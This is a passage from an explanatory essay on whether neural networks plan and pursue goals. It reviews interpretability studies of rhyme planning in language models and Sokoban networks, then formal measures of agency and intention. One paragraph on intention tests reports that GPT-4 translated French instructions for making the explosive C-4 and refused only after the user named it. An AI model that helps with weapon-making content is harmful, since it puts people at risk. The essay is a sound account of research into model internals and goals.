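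Experimenters need to test delay separately, because remembering a good object for 17 hours is different from choosing it for a need 17 hours away. Lind notes that the memories in his model last a long time, so a longer wait does little to exclude learned values. A better test would hold the delay constant and vary what the animal will need at the end of it. For example, an ape could learn to use both a tube and a hook, and then see which apparatus the experimenters were preparing for the next day. Several hundred practice trials with the same two pairings would spoil the test, because the ape could learn the rule "take the hook when you see the bottle". The experimenters would need a new combination of familiar parts, for which the animal was unlikely to have a stored answer.

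## Finding plans inside neural networks

Researchers can change what a raven sees or has just eaten, but they can't easily change which food it expects by altering its brain activity directly. They can do something close to that with an artificial neural network, a program made of many layers of simple numerical units. They can record and change the activity of any unit while the program runs, so they can look for a plan before the behaviour starts and test what happens when they remove the plan.

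Many of these studies use rhyming couplets. A *language model* is a neural network trained to continue text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have improvised, writing a sensible line up to "starving" and only then finding a word that rhymed. Or it might have chosen "rabbit" first, with the earlier words depending on that choice. The finished couplet looks the same either way, just as programs A and B produced the same eight moves while the target stayed still.

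### Reading activity and changing it

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a particular piece of information from a network's activity. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, gave language models the first lines of 1,200 couplets and let them write the second lines. They recorded each model's activity at the line break, before it wrote the second line. They then trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the final word from that activity, and tested them on the other 200. The final word was about eight tokens away on average. The probes predicted it far better than someone guessing from word frequencies could, whereas probes predicting a token eight places ahead in ordinary text did no better than such guessing.

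The rhyme is therefore readable at the line break, but the model may not use it there. Anyone can read on the traveller's suitcase label that she is going to Lisbon, but she doesn't use the label to find her gate. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a network that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of the later numbers, though the task requires no planning.

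In another of their examples, a model completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". It may already represent Austin when it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But it can predict "is" without knowing which city is the capital, so the representation probably doesn't affect the choice of "is". Representing a future word is therefore not enough for planning, which also requires the representation to affect what comes before that word.

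To test whether a network uses some information, researchers make a *causal intervention*, changing the network's internal activity and checking whether its output changes as predicted. They can suppress some activity, add to it (*steering*), or replace it with activity from another run (*patching*). For example, Ma and Rui ran models on a line ending in "fright" and on the same line ending in "fear", then copied activity from the second run into the first. When they did this at the last word of the line, one model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear".

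Interventions can mislead too. A strong enough change may break the model, so researchers need comparisons. As one comparison, Ma and Rui copied activity from an unrelated sentence about the weather, and the models almost never produced the other rhyme. They also acknowledge that a network might respond to inserted activity without relying on such activity when no one intervenes.

### Rabbit, habit and green

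Lindsey and colleagues set out to show that the model did not plan ahead, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). They approximated its workings with more readable units called *features*, then traced which features affected which. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word or a sound.

At the line break, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for words that rhymed with it, including "rabbit" and "habit". Both words were available before the model wrote "His". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model could write "His hunger was a powerful habit" (quoted in Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026, *What's the Plan?*). The intervention changed the middle of the line as well as its last word.

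The researchers also traced what led the model to write "like", three words before "rabbit". The "rabbit" features had promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". This is better evidence of planning than the presence of the "rabbit" features at the line break, because it connects the planned final word to the choice of an earlier word.

Next, the researchers added features for "green". The model wrote a sensible line ending in "green", although it no longer rhymed. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. In the carrot couplet, the change affected the last word only when they made it at the line break.

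Some of the altered lines led up to their endings more naturally than others. After a line about grey clouds and rain, the model wrote "And all the world is wet and green", where "green" follows naturally from the rain. In a verse about a bot named Claude, it wrote "who tried to be helpful and green", where "green" seems tacked on. An injected word can therefore determine how a line ends without much affecting the rest of it.

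Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. Anthropic cautions that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. Maar and colleagues note that the evidence is a small number of persuasive examples from one model. They say outsiders cannot check these examples because Anthropic has not released the model's inner workings.

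### A model that plans only sometimes

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned the rabbit experiment into a test with two parts:

- *Future-token encoding* means that a feature active at an early position promotes a token that the model will write later.
- *Precursor influence* means that suppressing this feature early on changes the next token and at least one other token on the way to the later one, and also removes the later token from the output.

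The model counts as planning only if the same feature passes both parts of the test. If a feature promotes the later token but affects the output only immediately before that token appears, that counts as improvisation.

Nainani and colleagues applied the test to Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about two billion *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. The model followed the carrot line with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature passed both parts of the test. Some features responded to sounds and others to compulsion, as in "had to grab". Features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the last word. Their working hypothesis is that cues of sound and theme combined late, so the model found its rhyme only when it reached the last word.

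The same model sometimes planned when it wrote programs. Nainani and colleagues examined 60 short programming problems that it could solve. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which programmers call element 1 because they count from zero. Just before the model wrote a comma, a feature was already promoting the "1" that would come eight tokens later. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, so the "1" never appeared and the program failed its test.

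In another problem, the model had to calculate a tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid. It used the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. A feature that promoted the "2" in this formula was already active at the word "find" in the instructions. Suppressing this feature made the model switch to a different method, which gave wrong answers.

This last case depends heavily on how one interprets the feature. Nainani and colleagues assume that if a feature strongly promotes "2", it is related to the "2" that comes later. But the feature might represent something broader about the problem, such as the kind of formula it needs, and suppressing that would also make the "2" disappear. They do set aside some doubtful cases as "can't say", such as those where the later word already appears in the instructions or the intervention produces nonsense.

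They also compared the model with an earlier version without extra training in following instructions. The earlier version solved the problems that needed only improvisation but did worse on those that involved planning. It still planned, but less effectively, so the extra training seems to have refined an existing ability.

### Why the rhyme studies disagree

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. They concluded that *implicit planning*, in which the plan exists only in a model's internal activity, is universal among them. They took ten families of rhymes and measured the average activity at the end of lines from each family. To steer a model from one family to another, they added the difference between the averages, slightly enlarged:

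`steering vector = 1.5 × (average for "-ain" lines − average for "-ick" lines)`

They added it at one position, either the last word of the first line or the line break. For example, after a line about a house built of "sturdy, reddish brick", Gemma 2 9B wrote that the house stood for years, "enduring every trick". When steered towards an "-ain" rhyme, the model favoured "enduring sun and rain".

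Maar and colleagues tested whether the wording of the second line led up to its rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. All the models supplied a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance. Lines written under steering toward a new rhyme family led to that family about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one.

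Ma and Rui reached a much narrower conclusion. They copied activity at the line break from one run to another in models with up to 70 billion parameters. This clearly redirected the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B. At the layer where the intervention worked best, 63 per cent of that model's lines ended in the other rhyme. The 95 per cent confidence interval was wide, at 48 to 78 per cent, because they used only five pairs of prompts. In the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models they tested, the intervention had almost no effect at any layer, even though probes could detect the rhyme at the line break.

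However, copying activity at the last word of the first line worked in most of the models. In Gemma-3-27B, the layers before about layer 30 relied on activity at that word, and the later layers relied on activity at the line break. Ma and Rui traced this change to five *attention heads*, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. These five alone reproduced about 90 per cent of the effect of replacing all the activity at the line break.

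The two studies' measurements conflict less than their conclusions. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the last word worked in every model, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma 2.

It is still disputed whether an effect at the last word of the first line is evidence of a plan. Changing the activity at "brick" to resemble that at "pain" may change the cue the model responds to without changing any plan. A poet who improvised every line would also end on a different rhyme if somebody changed the first line on her page. An effect at the line break is harder to explain this way, because the model has moved information about the rhyme to a position with no word to rhyme with.

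Maar and colleagues can reply that their deletion test suggests the words before the rhyme lead up to it. But this preparation may start late. In Gemma 2 9B, they found two attention heads that carried much of the rhyme information, and these usually made a difference towards the end of the line. For example, "sun and" prepares for "rain", but a poet could think of all three words after writing "enduring".

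Hanna and Ameisen got a more negative result. They distinguish *forward planning*, in which a representation of a later word or idea causes the model to produce that word or idea, from *backward planning*, in which the same representation causes the model to write words that suit it. They tested five Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. When they steered the models by suppressing one rhyme and boosting another at the end of the first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. But the steered models were no more likely to end a line with the new rhyme when given the words they had written under steering than when given the words of their original line. Hanna and Ameisen concluded there was little sign of strong backward planning.

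Hanna and Ameisen's result may differ from Maar and colleagues' partly because the tests differed. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it supplied the last word, so it might have produced the new rhyme after almost any line. Maar and colleagues removed both the steering and the first line, so only the second line could suggest an ending. Their test could therefore detect slight preparation that Hanna and Ameisen's would not.

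Hanna and Ameisen found clearer evidence of planning over shorter distances. They gave the models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is going to write "accountant" should first write "an". The smallest models always wrote "a", and only the largest wrote "an" reliably. Suppressing features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, and boosting them when a model had failed to write "an" made that word much more likely.

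A model that treats "an accountant" as one long word could write "an" without planning. Hanna and Ameisen reply that models also used a planned number to choose between "is" and "are" in sentences like "there is 1 dog left", where this explanation is much less plausible. Some models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out the number but didn't use it to choose the verb, and wrote "there are 1 dog".

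*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (Yan, Zhu and Sanborn, 2026) uses "planning" most loosely. Yan and colleagues asked two models for long lists of random guesses at people's heights and measured how well a model's activity at one point predicted its later guesses. Predictions got worse with distance, but as the lists grew, activity eight tokens before a guess came to explain nearly 80 per cent of the variation in one model's guesses and almost all of it in the other's. They propose that a model starts with a plan that fits the human prompt poorly, then settles on a better one as its own text accumulates.

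The height experiment doesn't establish this, because it didn't include any intervention on the activity. The models also always chose the most likely token, so a list could have fallen into a repeating pattern, like the even numbers, that was easy to predict even if the model had no plan. Each regression in this part of the study was trained on only 69 lists to relate thousands of activity values to the guesses, which makes a good fit less impressive.

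In a second experiment, the models were given 64 numbers drawn at random around a known average and had to continue the series. When the average was 50, the first number Llama-3.1-8B generated averaged 43.7. After it had generated 64 numbers, its next number averaged 49.2. This fits the proposal, but the other model showed no significant difference in any of the seven conditions.

Whether a model counts as planning can depend on the definition used. Suppose a model represents at the line break that its next line should end in "-ight", writes most of the line without using this information, then finishes with "in the night". Yan and colleagues would call this planning if the activity at the break predicted the ending. Ma and Rui would ask whether changing that activity changed the rhyme. Maar and colleagues would also accept changing the activity at the last word of the first line, and would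 count "in the" as preparation. Nainani and colleagues would look for a feature that promoted "night" itself and affected the words before it. Hanna and Ameisen would recognise forward planning, with backward planning over two words at most. They did find features of this kind in a small minority of couplets, including one for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night".

A plan's steps are chosen to achieve its goal, so Yan and colleagues' criterion is too weak. The most relevant evidence is therefore about the words in the middle of the line. Definitions do not explain why Gemma-3-27B uses the line break in a way that the larger Llama-3.1-70B does not, and Ma and Rui leave open whether the reason is Gemma's design or its training.

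Planning also grew stronger with model size in several of these studies. The language models studied are all small or old by the standards of late 2026, so a failure to plan in Qwen-3 14B is weak evidence about the largest current models.

### Planning in Sokoban and chess

Games make it easier to tell the goal from the steps toward it. In Sokoban, a player moves around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

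Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game through rewards. Unlike B, it had not been given a model of the game to search. They trained probes to read, for each square, whether the network would later push a box off it and in which direction. Together, the readings usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and these routes appeared before the boxes moved.

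These routes changed as the network computed. In one example, the network replaced a short route that proved impossible with a longer one. In another, it switched the target for one of the boxes. Bush and colleagues also made the network stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 games. The probes then became better at predicting what the network would eventually do, as one would expect if it was using the time to improve its plan.

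To test whether the network used these routes, the researchers designed levels in which a box could reach its target by a short route or a long one. The network normally took the short route. They then altered its activity to represent "never push a box here" along the short route and a push in the right direction at the start of the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the network solved the level by the long route 81 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for random changes of the same size. Similar interventions on the player's own path succeeded 99 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for random ones.

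*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how such a network builds its plan. The researchers studied a separately trained network of the same type and found they could read its plan without probes. Certain groups of units, which they call *path channels*, each correspond to a direction. High activity at a square in a "right" channel means a box reaching that square will go right.

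The network builds routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. When a route hits an obstacle, negative activity spreads back along it and erases its last few steps, so another route can take over. If two routes are equally good, the slightly more active one suppresses the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active.

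Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from one step to the next reduced the network's success rate by 58 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by about 10 per cent. The groups differ in size, but erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the success rate by 41 per cent.

This work also gives an example of a probe picking up information that the network does not use. Changing the channels for the player's movement redirected the player 53 per cent of the time, while using an earlier probe did so only 21 per cent of the time. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes had given weight to channels that merely varied along with the plan.

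Earlier, in 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues reported evidence that a chess-playing network had learned to look ahead. Bush and colleagues point out that this work did not investigate whether the network could plan more broadly. A network that represents a later move has looked beyond the present position, but it might not find another way to the same goal if its opponent blocked that move.

### Blocking the steps but keeping the end

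The Sokoban networks come closest to program B. They represent the target squares, their routes depend on where the targets are, and when a wall blocks one route, they can find another to the same target. Bush and colleagues also give examples of the network planning in levels where walls appear and disappear. But the networks can't take on a different kind of goal. Training has fixed their task as getting boxes onto targets, and nobody can simply ask them to leave one box where it is.

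Claude 3.5 Haiku is harder to judge because the answer depends on what its goal was. If the goal was to end the line with "rabbit", the researchers removed that goal by suppressing the word, and the model acquired a new one. If the goal was to rhyme with "grab it", then "rabbit" was only a means, and when the researchers blocked it, the model reached the same goal with "habit". The second reading makes the result look like a revised plan. But when the researchers injected "green", the model gave up the rhyme and built its line towards the new word. A planner whose goal was to rhyme should have rejected "green", unless the injection was too strong to resist.

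| System | Does a state stand for the end? | Do the steps depend on it? | If the steps are blocked, do others serve the same end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, carrot couplet | Yes, "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break | Yes, including the word "like" | Perhaps, if the end is to rhyme |
| Gemma-2-2B, carrot couplet | Only when it reaches the last word | No sign of it | Does not arise without a plan |
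| Gemma-3-27B, couplets | Yes, the rhyme at the line break | Probably, at least near the end of the line | No direct test |
| Qwen-3 14B, "a" or "an" | Yes, a word such as "accountant" | Yes, for the word just before | No direct test |
| Sokoban networks | Yes, the target squares | Yes, the routes grow back from them | Yes, another route replaces the blocked one |

A better test for couplets would leave the planned word unchanged and block the model's usual route to it. Researchers could check that the "rabbit" features were active at the line break, then prevent the model from writing "like", or make it begin the line with "The farmer". If the model was only following a familiar phrase, it would probably lose "rabbit" along with "like a starving". If it was planning for "rabbit", it should find another way to reach the word, such as having the farmer chase a rabbit. Even that result would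 not settle whether the model intended to write "rabbit", because Bratman holds that an intention requires more than representing an end that guides the steps towards it.

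## Definitions and scores for goals in machines

A network can represent an end and choose steps toward it, but whether it has a goal, or intends anything, depends partly on what those words mean. Computer scientists have tried to define them precisely enough for an investigator to apply them by following a procedure, but the vocabulary is not yet settled. Lassiter and Bent (2026) report in *Defining AI Agents* that "agent" still has no standard definition, and that people use the word both for a program that calls a tool and for one that pursues an objective over many steps. OpenAI's definition emphasises completing tasks independently, while Anthropic's emphasises control over how they are done.

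Suppose a cleaning robot is heading towards a stain on the carpet, and a vase stands on the direct route. The robot knocks over the vase and breaks it, then carries on and scrubs the stain. Its owner may wonder whether the robot had a goal and, if so, whether breaking the vase was part of it.

### Adapting to different consequences

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each situation. A rock of the right size can block a pipe, but it is not an agent because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

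In the main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slips the opposite way from the one it chose. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it chooses left, 0.30. If someone starts putting the cheese on the left 90 per cent of the time, these figures swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn this should choose left. It should also choose left if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice gets worse and the mouse slips three times in four.

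The same kind of experiment can separate what a system values for its own sake from what it values as a means:

1. Change how one part of the world works, keep the rest the same, and let the system find out about the change.
2. Check whether its policy changes.
3. If it does, stop that part of the world from affecting anything else, and repeat the change. If the policy still responds, the system values that part for its own sake. If not, that part was only a means.
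4. Stop the system's action from having any effect, and repeat the change once more. If the policy still responds, it was not responding for the sake of the action's effects.

The mouse cares about its position only as a means of getting the cheese. If its position no longer affected its chance of success, the mouse would have no reason to take account of the ice.

To test the cleaning robot, its owner could replace the cleaning fluid with ink and let the robot detect that scrubbing now makes the stain worse. If it stops scrubbing, it passes the test for an agent, and the stain was one of the things it responded to. She could then replace the china vase with a rubber one. If the robot drives straight at both, it is not responding to whether the vase breaks. If it goes round the china vase but not the rubber one, it may value the vase, or it may only be avoiding shards that would jam its wheels.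 To tell which, she could fit wheels that roll over shards.

The test requires the system itself to be able to adapt. A thermostat would not adapt if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, so Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count. They say the same of most systems that learn through rewards, because their policies are fixed once training ends. If the robot did all its learning in the factory, it will go on scrubbing with ink, and only the robot and its training together are an agent. This is a reasonable account of where the robot's purpose came from, but it is awkward for an owner who wants to know about the robot alone.

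The definition is also about behaviour, so it can't distinguish program B from the table that stores B's routes. If a new map counts as information about where each move leads, they adapt to it equally well. The procedure is guaranteed to give the right answer only under strong assumptions, including that any agent present chooses the best policy after every change. In one of the paper's examples, a person and a robot share a goal, and the procedure wrongly treats them as a single agent.

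### Which outcomes a machine intends

Even if the robot is an agent, its owner doesn't know whether it intended to break the vase. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent as intending an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that other action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. For example, Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she would no longer want to water them if they were sure to grow anyway.

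Leaving aside a refinement for outcomes that depend on chance, the central condition is:

`E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with Y as it would be under π]`

Here π is the policy the agent followed, π̂ is an alternative, U is the agent's *utility* (how good the result is for it) and E is the expected value. Y is the set of outcomes that the definition holds fixed. Y must contain no unnecessary outcomes, or it could include side effects as well as the agent's reasons for acting.

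Suppose a clean carpet is worth 10 to the robot, and driving straight to the stain and scrubbing it uses 4 in battery power. Cleaning then has a utility of 6, and staying in the dock 0. If the stain were sure to disappear anyway, staying in the dock would be worth 10, which is more than 6, so the robot intends to remove the stain. If the vase were sure to break anyway, staying would still be worth 0, so the robot doesn't intend to break it. Fixing both outcomes would also make staying worth 10, but the broken vase adds nothing to that value, so the definition excludes it from what the robot intends.

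The result changes if the only cleaning fluid is inside the vase. Suppose the robot has to drive out of its way to smash the vase, which raises the battery penalty to 6 and leaves a utility of 4. If the vase were going to break and release the fluid anyway, driving straight to the stain would have a utility of 6. The robot therefore intends to break the vase, as a means. Bratman draws the same distinction between his two bombers.

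The definition covers what lawyers call direct intent. The law also recognises indirect intent, which includes side effects that are almost certain. Someone who blows up a plane for the insurance money indirectly intends to kill the passengers, even if he gains nothing from their deaths. A robot that knew the vase would break intended the breakage in this weaker sense. An owner who wants compensation may care more about what the robot knew than about its reasons.

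An investigator usually doesn't know a machine's utilities or beliefs, so Ward and colleagues add a version that relies only on behaviour. The investigator guarantees the outcome and sees whether the system does something else. Ward and colleagues apply this test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a coin normally lies at the far end of each level. One trained player carried on to the end even when researchers put the coin right in front of it, so it had not intended to get the coin. A second player, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end once it had a coin within reach. The robot's owner could likewise clean the stain herself one morning and see whether the robot stays in its dock.

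They also tried the method on the language model GPT-4, which they told to make a user say "banana". GPT-4 stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana at the start, but kept hinting at a banana when the user mentioned an apple instead. The test therefore counts "banana" as intended and "apple" as unintended.

Another trial is harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, since it refused once he already had the knowledge. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Alternatively, it may have recognised this from the start, and the new wording may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

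The added sentence did more than guarantee the outcome, and the same problem could easily arise with the robot. If its owner breaks the vase in advance, the robot may take another route to avoid the shards, and she might wrongly conclude that it had chosen its original route to break the vase. A better test would be to remove the vase and leave the floor clear, though that changes the outcome instead of guaranteeing it.

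The definition also assumes that the agent chose what it did. It concerns why an agent picked one policy over another, so it does not apply to Davidson's climber, whose grip failed before she had picked anything.

Later work has tried to measure intention by degree. *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis by Cano Córdoba (2025), proposes numerical measures of agency and an "intention quotient" for systems that act under uncertainty. He uses them to look back at cases where an autonomous system has caused harm and to help decide who is responsible.

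### Scoring a goal by what it predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's view into a number. They score a system by how much better an observer can predict its actions by assuming that it has a given goal than by guessing:

`MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(action | situation) − log(1 / number of possible actions) ) ]`

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. The policy π is what the system actually does, and π′ is a prediction of it. Each goal has a family of predictions, which range from very poor to perfect pursuit of that goal. Each prediction is as random as its level of success allows, so that it assumes nothing beyond the goal. The score uses the prediction that best fits π.

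A mouse that can see which side the cheese is on might go towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8. Using natural logarithms, the average log probability of this prediction is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing with equal probabilities. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options. Ten choices among four options could yield up to 13.9, so scores from tasks of different sizes are not directly comparable.

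Suppose each morning there is a stain on either the left or the right side of the room, with equal chances, and the robot always goes to that side. If the vase is there too, the robot breaks it. The scores for two possible goals then depend on where the owner puts the vase:

| Where the vase stands | Score for "remove the stain" | Score for "break the vase" |
|---|---|---|
| Always on the same side as the stain | 0.69 | 0.69 |
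| On the same side three mornings in four | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| On the same side half the time | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always on the other side | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The last row looks odd because the robot never breaks the vase. The measure scores always missing a goal as highly as always reaching it, since neither is likely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that such cases could be given a negative score, which would suggest that the robot is avoiding breaking the vase. In the first row, a robot whose only goal concerns stains is indistinguishable from one whose only goal is to smash vases.

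They tested the measure on a grid of four by ten squares with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew the player towards it. As they enlarged the target from one square to four, a perfect player's score for the true goal fell, because the goal became easier to reach by luck. When they instead used a computer search to find the goal that fitted best, the score stayed high, because the player always went to the nearest target squares and so those looked like its only goal. Similarly, a robot that will clean any stain but starts with the closest could look as if its goal were to clean only the stains near its dock.

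The measure would give a thermostat a good score, since the goal of keeping the room at twenty degrees predicts its switching very well. But Kenton and colleagues' definition excludes the thermostat, because it would not adapt if its heater were replaced with a cooler.

### What behaviour leaves open

Many goals can fit the same behaviour, and the vase that always stands beside the stain is a mild example. In the extreme case, an observer can credit any system with the goal of doing exactly what it did, so every policy without randomness would get the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring only goals about the system's surroundings, not its own actions. They note that penalising complicated goals would be another approach. Their method has a drawback for language models, whose actions are the text they write, because a score for goals about that text alone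 would be largely uninformative.

Neither remedy helps with the vase, because "remove the stain" and "break the vase" are both simple goals about the room. To tell them apart, the owner has to move the vase and watch again. MacDermott and colleagues accept that their score covers only the situations a system has been in, and suggest that experiments like those of Kenton and colleagues might separate a system's true goals from goals that merely happened to fit its behaviour.

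A low score is also ambiguous. A robot that leaves most stains behind may be only weakly directed at cleaning, or it may be poor at detecting stains. Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the goal-directedness of large language models*, separate these explanations by measuring how goal-directed a system is relative to its abilities. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, report that the 2025 work found that goal-directedness in language models differs measurably from performance and carries over from one task to another.

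For example, suppose separate tests show that the robot notices 80 per cent of stains, reaches 90 per cent of the places it heads for and can scrub out half of the stains it reaches. If these abilities are independent and it uses them fully, it should remove 36 per cent of the stains. If it does, its limited abilities fully explain its poor record. If it removes only 18 per cent, it is achieving half of what it could, and the owner can start to ask whether it is trying. This comparison works only if the separate tests measure real ability, and a system that doesn't try in the house may not try in the tests either.

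Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) proved limits on what anyone can learn about an agent's goals from its behaviour. As Arghal and colleagues summarise the result, the limits come from differences between the agent's model of the world and the world itself, and from changes in the agent's circumstances. For example, a robot that hits a vase may not care about vases, or it may want to spare them but have a map that places this one half a metre too far left. Both robots drive the same way in this room, but in a house where the map is accurate, only the first will break vases.

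Arghal and colleagues cite work by Amin and Singh showing that an observer who can design an agent's environments at will can in principle identify its goal. But this works only if the agent sees everything, pursues its goal perfectly and keeps the same goal in any new environment. Arghal and colleagues think language models are unlikely to meet those conditions.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object more radically in *Goal-directedness is in the eye of the beholder*. According to Arghal and colleagues, they argue that behavioural measures fail when goals are underspecified or coarse, when there is uncertainty, and when several agents act together. The owner might describe the robot's goal as removing stains or as keeping the house tidy. If the goal is tidiness, a floor covered in shards is a failure. If two robots clean the house together, it may be unclear whether each has its own goal.

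MacDermott and colleagues concede part of this. Their score depends heavily on which features of the world the observer measures and how finely, so they treat it as the evidence those features provide about a system's goals. A low score may only mean that the observer measured the wrong thing. But once she has chosen the features, she can't choose the result. If the robot leaves shards on the carpet every day, "keep the house tidy" will predict its behaviour badly, however much she likes that description. This reply doesn't cover cases where two descriptions always predict equally well, and the choice between those may be up to the observer.

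### A language model in a maze

Another response to these problems is to look inside the system as well. Arghal and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI. They gave it a text picture of a square grid with walls, and it had to move to a goal square one step at a time. The grids had 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 cells a side and ranged from fully open to maze-like. The model attempted ten grids for each combination of size and wall density, ten times each.

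The model's moves got worse as the task got harder. About 97 per cent of its moves were the best available on the smallest grids, compared with 79 per cent on the largest. The researchers then altered the grids in ways that kept the difficulty the same, by reflecting them, rotating them by a quarter turn, transposing them or swapping the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the maze itself and not to incidental details of its layout.

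Next they added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. Then they removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In a third maze, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model collected that key in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of runs, compared with 76 per cent when there was no key.

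The researchers conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in its instructions. Under Ward and colleagues' test, if the model started with the key and no longer strayed towards the key's usual square, that would be some evidence that it had been trying to get the key.

The researchers also trained probes to read a map of the grid from the model's activity just before it began to reason in words. The best probes identified about 70 per cent of the cells correctly, and up to 76 per cent on grids of 11 by 11. Simpler linear probes identified only 39 per cent on those grids. The map was vague about walls but placed the model and the goal roughly correctly, with an average error of less than two squares. After the model had reasoned, accuracy fell from 75 to 60 per cent.

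An investigator can deal with the robot whose map is wrong by decoding the map and comparing the robot's moves with what it seems to believe. When Arghal and colleagues did this with a language model, an average of 58 per cent of the moves that were mistaken on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one. They conclude that many of the model's failures came from a poor picture of the maze and not from a lack of goal-directedness.

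This evidence is suggestive but not strong. Overall, the decoded maps fitted the model's moves slightly worse than the real grids did, at about 83 per cent compared with 87. The researchers blame their method of picking only one square each for the goal and the model. When they allowed several candidates for each, the maps fitted better than the real grids, but extra candidates also give any move more chances to fit. Two of the four moves are also often equally good in an open grid, so some mistakes will fit a wrong map by chance.

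Another set of probes predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. The best of them got the next move right 42 per cent of the time before the model reasoned and 66 per cent afterwards. But it predicted longer sequences better before reasoning, when it got all of the next five moves right 7 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity from the overall route to the immediate step. Random guessing would get five moves right about once in a thousand tries, but routes through a grid often repeat the same direction, so a probe that detected only the model's rough heading could easily do better.

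The researchers made a preliminary attempt to change the model's moves by altering its activity. This worked only when they altered every layer at once, either where the model read the grid or just before it gave its move. Altering a single layer at the positions where the probes had found the map had no effect. The probes therefore show that the model's activity contains the map, but nobody has yet shown that the model uses it to choose its moves.

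The study used fully visible grids because the model did badly when part of the maze was hidden. It went back over places it had already visited and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a leading model at the time, did the same. In a partly hidden maze, it would have been hard to tell whether a model failed because its goal was weak or because it navigated poorly.

### The Functional Intentionality Test

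A regulator or an employer may need to decide how closely to supervise a system without being able to read its inner workings. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose the Functional Intentionality Test for this purpose. They say explicitly that it doesn't measure consciousness or legal personhood. An evaluator gives the system a score from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions, which they draw from American case law and from philosophers including Bratman and Anscombe:

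- *Purpose* is behaviour organised around a stable objective.
- *Foresight* is anticipating later consequences.
- *Volition* is starting actions without a prompt.
- *Temporal commitment* is persisting over time and through interruptions.
- *Coherence* is fitting means to ends consistently from step to step.

The overall score is the plain average:

`FIT score = (P + F + V + T + C) / 5`

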